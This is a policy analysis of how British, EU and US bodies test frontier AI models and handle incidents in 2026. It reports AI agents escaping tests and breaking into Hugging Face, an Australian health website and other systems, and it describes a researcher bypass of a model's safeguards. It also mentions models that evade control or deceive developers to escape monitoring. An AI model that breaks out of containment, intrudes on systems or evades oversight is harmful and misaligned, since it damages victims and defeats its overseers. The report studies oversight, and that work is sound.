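The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Many of its senior people come from the AI industry. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

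AI companies give the institute access to leading models before release. Its staff measure how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. They attack its safeguards to see whether a determined user could get past them. They also study whether the model does what its developers intended, and whether it could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. The institute tests models after release too, so it has some chance of catching a late change like the one Boeing made to the 737 MAX. It publishes many of its tools, so outside researchers can build on its tests.

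Most evidence of what these tests find comes from the companies, which publish a "system card" with each major model describing the model and its tests. In several of these cards, the developer credits the institute with finding ways around the model's safeguards, and in some cases the developer fixed them before release. This is good evidence that the institute finds real faults, because a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. But the cards are a poor guide to how many faults it finds, because a company can leave out a disagreement or a fault it chose not to fix.

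The institute's findings can reach ministers quickly. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Beaumont's old agency, GCHQ, includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations defend themselves against hacking. These connections matter because the institute can only report its findings, not act on them. But they depend on particular people, and a new prime minister might choose a different adviser.

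The route worked for Mythos, an Anthropic model with a strong ability to hack. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* reports that the institute published thorough tests of the model's cyber abilities within six days, and that the government then wrote to business leaders. The EU had no binding right to test Mythos at the time. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory in August. Anthropic had meanwhile offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access.

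The Mythos case is better evidence that the institute can assess a danger than that it can detect one, because the institute was responding to news about the model and people had already begun to discuss the danger it measured. The test was still useful, because a business deciding whether to repair its systems urgently has more reason to believe a government test than a company's description of its own product.

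### When access stops

If a company refuses to share a model, the institute has no legal remedy. It can wait and test the public version, or ministers can complain. But a refusal would probably embarrass the company, and companies that cooperate get free expert testing.

In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the restriction more broadly, as a block on testing bodies outside the United States. By 12 October the institute was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that this followed work with the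 developers and the US government.

The interruption was short, but companies finish and release models so quickly that an early warning may only be useful for a few weeks. The institute's skill made no difference while it lacked access. British legislation might not have helped much either, since the companies would still have had to choose between a British demand and a request from their own president. Britain regained access through diplomacy, and the quality of the institute's work may well have helped its case.

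Relying on goodwill could also affect what the institute says, because testers who need a company's invitation to examine its next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

### More money, but no new powers

In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for research, testing new systems and developing technical standards. The sum equals almost two years of the institute's current funding, but its effect will depend on how long it has to last. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security breaches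 during testing.

The Budget later that month also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, according to Professional Security. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, do something nobody authorised. Separately, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has asked the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to work with a government department on ways to contain such incidents.

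The new unit could fill a gap. The institute tests what a model can do, but once an agent is attacking a hospital's computers, somebody has to trace it, work out what it is doing and get it switched off. Those investigators would need the company's logs, and the government has not yet given anyone a new power to demand them. Narayan said ministers would look at how a bill on cyber security could require reports of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained no timetable and no obligation on developers. She adds in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims, such as companies that run essential services.

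If only victims had to report intrusions, the earliest signs would go unreported. A water company can report an intrusion only after noticing it, and may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. The developer may have seen the same agent behaving strangely in a test weeks before.

### What the EU AI Office can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Office's four main powers: it can request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is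 higher. According to Mondaq, the Office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU in serious cases. It can fine a company for giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes what companies have to tell the Office without being asked, and when. A developer must notify the Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under a voluntary code of practice, the developer then submits a general plan for managing such risks and, by the time of release, a report on that model's tests and safeguards. It must also report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta has refused.

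This gives the Office much more information than the public has, but a company can still release a model without waiting for approval. A company acting in good faith can also send its report on the model's tests up to 15 working days late, so officials may first read about a fault three weeks after the public has started using the model. Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market by calling its application incomplete, but an official in Brussels who thinks a report is incomplete has to persuade the Commission to act against a product that may already have millions of users.

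The arrangements for incidents also leave a lot to the companies. A developer must report a serious incident only if it can establish that the model caused it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this is often hard with agents, because the harm may come from a combination of the model, its tools and other firms' software. Under the code, the developer also proposes what the regulator should do in response. The Commission can decide otherwise, but it needs people who can tell whether the proposal is adequate.

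### How many specialists the Office has

Published counts of the AI safety unit's staff differ slightly. Virkkunen told Parliament that it had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the unit had 38 of the Office's 145 staff. Another 34 worked on regulation and compliance. The unit therefore had about 40 people, and somewhat fewer specialists because not all of its staff were technical.

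AP reported on 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office. Soares clarifies that the Commission had proposed 38 posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have fewer than 80 people. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice had recommended 100. A report by the research group Pour Demain, summarised in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

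These recommendations come from people who want strong enforcement, so they may overstate the staff needed. But the unit also looks small by other comparisons. METR, a private evaluator that works almost entirely on risks from AI agents, had about 30 staff. The British institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the unit has people, pays them better and doesn't have to prepare legal cases. Gardhouse and colleagues add that it was unclear where the Office would get the computing power to evaluate frontier models, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

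The AI Office is getting some of the technical expertise it lacks from outside. The European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of agents. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

More specialists would also make the fines more effective, because a large fine deters little if the company is unlikely to be caught. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, but if the Office had a one-in-20 chance of noticing a hidden test result, the expected fine would be at most €30 million.

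Political pressure could reduce the deterrent further. After the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Soares reports that, before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission's leaders urging them to use the new powers with confidence. One of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, thought the first three to six months would influence enforcement for years. Because so few people worked on enforcement, she wanted the Office to concentrate on the companies with the most capable models.

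### The first requests for information

The Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Some accounts, including Mondaq's, give 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used the powers that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a spokesman's confirmation from the same day. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen the following weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* quotes.

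In its requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected those models from theft, by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every developer of such models received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

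The safety questions were sensible, and someone who knew the field had evidently helped choose them. For example, officials can learn a good deal about whether anyone could contradict a company's own tests by asking how it treats outside evaluators. But the answers come from the company. If it does not reply, the Commission can ask again and eventually fine it, though such a fine does not help officials recognise a misleading answer.

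Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information" and describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The European Commission says that technical discussions with companies remain its first choice for checking compliance. That may be wise for a small unit, since companies are likely to explain more in a discussion than in a legal reply. It also means that the Office, like the British institute, relies on companies' goodwill for much of its information.

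### The summer's incidents

The Commission's handling of two incidents gives an early indication of how quickly it works. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-July | The OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face |
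| 31 July | Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew |
| 2 August | The AI Office gained its enforcement powers |
| 24 August | It sent its first formal requests, on general safety practices and copyright |
| 9 October | The EU's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | Euronews reported that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents |

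The date in the last row comes from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews article and says that the Office sent these requests because it found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient. Someone at the Office had therefore read the documents and noticed what was missing, a judgement that a generalist might have found difficult. But about ten weeks passed between the Office gaining its powers and its formal questions about the incidents becoming public, although discussions continued during that time. An agent that was still loose would have needed a much faster response.

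The companies may also dispute whether the law applies. Some legal experts argue that the AI Act covers only models on the market, and these models were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests this reading could lead to the first legal fights.

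If the official is right, the Office gains authority over a test only once the test has gone wrong, which would be alarm oversight, however skilled the staff. An analyst named Farrell, whose argument appears in *Trilogue Breakdown*, reads the Act more broadly, as already covering serious cyber risks throughout a model's life, including early training, if the company plans to offer the model in the EU. The duty to notify the Office about a model still in training supports this reading. Until a court decides, a company that wants to keep officials away from an unreleased model can argue for the official's narrower reading.

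### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026 to advise the AI Office and national authorities. Its members serve for two years, and most work in universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on both the panel and the British institute's advisory board.

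National politics influenced the selection. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, explains that member states insisted on at least one expert each, and that at least 80 per cent of the panel must come from the EU and four associated countries. He doubted that every very small country would have someone with deep knowledge of frontier models, and warned against appointing "AI generalists", who know about AI in public services but not the latest technical developments. He wanted people who had tested models from outside the companies. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists members with expertise in model evaluation, cyberattacks and computer security, so the Commission met his concern at least in part.

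The panel's most distinctive power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. The procedure has six steps.

1. Panel members must have a reason for suspicion. They may suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk to the EU as a whole, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
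2. If the members need more evidence, one of them can ask the Commission to demand it from the company. A third of the panel must agree, which means 20 people when every seat is filled. The Office can refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).
3. At least a simple majority of the members must vote for the alert, as SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* sets out. On a full panel, that means 31 people.
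4. The panel sends the alert to the Office with its reasons, the relevant facts and a contact at the company. EUR-Lex specifies a secure channel for the alert and its evidence.
5. The Office can ask for more information. Until it arrives, the alert does not count as complete, under SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts*.
6. The Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then use its powers to demand documents, test the model or require changes.

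The last step is optional. The Act, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), uses the word "may", so the panel can warn officials of a danger but cannot make them act. The Office can also send a company questions without an alert, as it did in August. An alert is useful mainly because it brings the matter to the member states and puts a majority of the EU's chosen experts on record. That would make it hard for officials to claim later that they had not understood the warning.

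Requiring 31 votes for an alert should prevent frivolous alerts, but it could also delay good ones. The ten or so members who know most about cyberattacks might see a clear sign that a model's hacking ability is dangerous. They would still have to persuade at least 20 colleagues from other fields, who would be judging a technical argument partly on trust. The panel could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance to vote quickly when its specialists in a subject are unanimous.

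The panel has already influenced enforcement without issuing an alert. After its special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, it contributed questions to the requests the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the two companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The first question is the best of the three, because a company that has disclosed one breach may have had others that it considered too minor to mention.

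There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert, and the Commission's account of its work up to 25 November does not mention one. The panel may have issued one privately, since it has to protect companies' confidential information. But in September, Moës and another member, Adam Gleave, told a conference that the world had so far avoided a major catastrophe either by chance or because the escaped models had very specific aims, according to El Cronista's *AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*. The panel may have thought an alert unnecessary because the Office was already investigating. It was also new, and did not meet in person until 23 November.

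### Who noticed first

On the public record, the EU did not detect either of the summer's main incidents. A Commission official said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the news came out. That is a small success for the EU's rules and its contacts with companies, but officials learned of the incidents only after the harm had occurred, and from the companies responsible for it.

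In a third, less reassuring case, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health website in June 2026, and the public did not hear about it until September. El Cronista reports that independent researchers, not the technology companies, discovered breaches in Australia's health system. Nothing published suggests that the British institute or the AI Office knew of the attack before September. Neither is responsible for Australia, but an agent that can break into a government website there can probably do so elsewhere. The Office was still asking for a full list of escapes in the autumn, which suggests that it did not have one.

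There is also no public evidence that the British institute knew about the July incidents before the companies disclosed them. This is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because the institute tests what a model can do, and the break-ins happened during tests that other people were running. To detect the break-ins, its staff would have needed to see the companies' logs as the tests ran. They might have warned OpenAI or Anthropic beforehand that a model was capable of such an attack, and the companies might have ignored the warning or taken precautions that failed. If so, the institute did its work well, but there is no public record of it.

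The institute's clearest successes are the cases where companies have credited it with finding weaknesses in their safeguards before release. By early December 2026 the AI Office had no comparable public record, but it had held its powers for only four months. It may have persuaded companies in private discussions since 2025 to improve their safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell how often, or whether the companies would have made the same changes anyway.

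Farrell recommends combining British expertise with the EU's legal powers. The AI Act allows a step towards this, because members of the scientific panel may carry out evaluations for the Office. A company could not then refuse these specialists access to a model that the Act covers, and the Office could order changes if they found a serious fault. But the arrangement would work only when the Office had decided that a model was worth testing. That decision depends on somebody noticing the first odd result, and at present that person usually works for the company.

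## The United States in 2026: a small expert centre and decisions made above it

Another company can also be the first to find an odd result. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and by the following evening the US government had forced the model off the market. The government had its own experts on frontier AI, in a small office at the Commerce Department, but they seem to have had little influence on the decision.

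### The testing centre

The centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The centre tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements, evaluates foreign models, and is supposed to coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks. As Transformer points out, no statute gives it any of these jobs, so a company can refuse a test and an official can ignore the result.

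Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund raises this year's total to about $15 million. The loan probably explains why the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts it at roughly a sixth. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

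The centre's few staff are well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But companies' system cards include little about what the staff have found. According to Transformer, the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several faults that the British institute found and none that the centre found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has three sections on the British institute's tests. The card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, did include a section on the centre's cyber tests. Some of the centre's findings may be too sensitive to publish.

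### Five decisions in four weeks

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who was behind it | What the centre did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Senior White House and cabinet officials, who asked Trump to authorise it | Had apparently tested the model days earlier |
| 26 June | Let more than 100 organisations use Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Had held technical meetings with Anthropic |
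| 26 June | Limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | Not public |
| 30 June | Lift the remaining restrictions on Anthropic | Lutnick, under pressure from other senior officials | Tested the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic |
| 9 July | Release GPT-5.6 to the public | Disputed between the White House and a source close to the events | Tested the model first |

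On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order ruled out any compulsory licence. Officials had 60 days to decide which models the order should cover, so they had no settled procedure when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the signing. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

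Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* quotes unnamed officials who had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos and then learned that about 50 more had it. One of the 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency wanted to restrict the model through export controls, while others in the administration urged caution. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had withheld any partner's name.

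### How the warning reached the government

Accounts differ on how Amazon's finding reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to mention it on 11 June during a call about something else, and that White House officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* (Hindustan Times), which summarises a Politico report, cites a source who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. The difference matters for early detection because the government was lucky to hear of the problem when it did if the first account is right, but was already looking for problems if the second is.

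The next day Bessent met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other senior officials. Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick then joined three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wanted him to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but he thought they had misunderstood the problem. The administration gave the company 90 minutes to fix the bypass or remove the models.

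At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Business Standard) reports that the letter cited export laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company argues that withdrawing models for such faults would stop almost every new release in the industry, but it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out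 in law.

Most of the technical discussions came after the order. Transformer reports that the centre's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on what the model could do and that his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline, with little apparent effect on the outcome. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials on the Monday, three days after Lutnick's letter. The administration complained that Anthropic's experts had taken until Sunday night to reach Washington. The company replied that its senior technical staff had met officials online throughout the weekend.

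### How dangerous the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

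Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report, also thought it did not justify export controls. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she explains that Fable refused to review some code for security problems but fixed it when asked. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the fixes into scripts that tested them. Finding and fixing such flaws is ordinary defensive work, though an attacker can also use a list of them.

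Officials may have had another reason besides the bypass. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. A ban on foreign users would make more sense as a response to that fear than to the bypass, which Americans could use too.

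The form of the order may also just reflect the law available to officials. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously advised that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and a bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

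### The reversal

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (letter quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while another White House official pushed for different terms.

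Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for government research. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

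Anthropic also says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's specialists thought well of the safeguards that senior officials had found inadequate. But this account comes from the company whose safeguards they tested, and the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that same month.

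### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when it announced a limited release on 26 June. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, says the request for a phased release came out of talks with Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick then called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against going ahead without agreement from more agencies.

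Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) likewise reports that the government had approved the 20 or so companies. OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), is more careful and says that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. It adds that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

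The centre then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved a broad release, which followed two days later. A White House official denied that the administration had approved it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The executive order does not require permission, as the official said. But the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional.

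The centre's tests had a better chance of mattering here because they came before the wider release, but it is still unclear whether they changed anything. The government has not said what the centre found, what result would have delayed the model further, or who would have made that decision.

### What the decisions show about generalists

These cases are good evidence that generalists can act fast. Bessent and Lutnick had both spent their careers in finance, yet the government went from Jassy's call to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who knew far more about their subject, never finished their enforcement agreement. The shutdown was also reversible, and it lasted about two and a half weeks. It deprived many people of a useful tool, including some who were defending computer systems, but if the danger was real, that was a minor harm by comparison.

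The evidence on judgement is less favourable. Anthropic says the US government helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, and officials reportedly raised no objection to the launch. If Amazon's bypass was dangerous, government testers had either missed it or failed to get anyone to act on it. If it was minor, senior officials misjudged it. The public evidence suggests that it was minor and that officials misjudged it, since an outside expert agreed with Anthropic and the company says much weaker models could do the same work.

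But most people who have spoken openly are on one side, and officials may have had secret evidence that supported the other. The agencies that pushed for export controls included the National Security Agency, which employs many experts on hacking, so senior officials may have been following one group of specialists and ignoring another. That would make the case a poor example of generalists acting without expert advice, though it would still show how hard it is to choose between experts. A published assessment from the centre could have helped settle how serious the bypass was.

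The two cases are weak evidence that waiting for an alarm is a poor way to detect problems early. Amazon could find the bypass because Fable was already on sale, and its warning reached the Treasury Secretary because its chief executive could reach him by phone. An independent researcher with the same finding might have waited much longer. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face escaped from its test only days after GPT-5.6 went on general release. Officials had spent weeks on who could use finished products, but those decisions could not contain a model that was still inside the company.

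### Closer to the White House

The centre had three heads in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. MeriTalk cites a report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company, though keeping recent employees of AI companies out of the job could also be a sensible precaution against capture by industry. By removing Burns, the administration lost a leader who knew the technology from working at an AI company.

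His replacement, Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July, after three months, and the administration did not explain why. Arvind Raman, the head of the standards institute and a former dean of engineering, also became acting director. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the White House had left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. By early November the centre still had no permanent director.

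The public could also see less of the centre's work. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. Publication of the centre's assessments, which had covered Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, stopped in June, and members of Congress began asking about the halt in August.

In October The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to CNA, a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated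 Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money. The centre already had little independence, since the White House had removed one director and the administration had stopped its reports while it still answered to the Commerce Department. The offices of Kratsios and Cairncross were the two that had asked for a phased release of GPT-5.6, so the centre's staff would be reporting to people who make the decisions.

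The British institute also benefits from close links with its government, but it publishes much of its work. If the American centre could publish again, outsiders could check whether its findings had changed under its new managers. Otherwise, the public could not tell whether the White House had ignored a warning or nobody had given one.

### Proposals for a regulator

A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and allow it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. Kratsios told him at a July hearing that the centre would benefit from more resources, partly because companies pay experts so much more than the government does. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but companies and officials could still ignore its findings.

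Three proposals would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. Amodei made a similar proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| Proposal | Technical staff and access | Power to block |
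| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator with a system of evaluations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A regulator with a system of evaluations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Can block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
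| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside companies, and outside testing | Can block risky training |

Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market while officials had doubts, as a new drug does. That would give a specialist with doubts much more influence than the centre had over Fable, but the Act alone would not show officials what a company does with a model before asking for approval.

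The SAFE AI Act does more for early detection, because evaluators inside a company might see an internal test go wrong. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in this field. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding standards, so it would leave more to officials' judgement, and the quality of the regulator's staff would matter even more. An office of the centre's present size could not do any of these jobs well.

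Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). It is reasonable to worry about a company helping to write its own rules, because a large company can afford assessments and delays that might ruin a smaller one, and a compulsory wait could help whoever is already ahead.

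However, government evaluators inside Anthropic would make officials less dependent on what the company tells them, and so harder to capture. The present system is also open to industry influence. Transformer lists Sacks and several business leaders among those who competed to influence the decision on Mythos and Fable, and none of them had to make their arguments in public.

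## American states and the reporting of AI incidents

By the time Congress was considering those bills, three states had passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to report dangerous incidents. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. California sends the reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles fires, earthquakes and cyberattacks on public bodies. This is the clearest example so far of general administrators providing alarm oversight of frontier AI. One incident offers some evidence of how well it works. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the office said the law did not cover the break-in.

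### What developers have to report

California's legislature wanted incident reports so that the government could "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to dangerous new capabilities, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). But developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds involve harm that has already happened. That harm ranges from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to tell the state unless somebody got hurt.

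The fourth kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are at imminent risk, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of the emergency office. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

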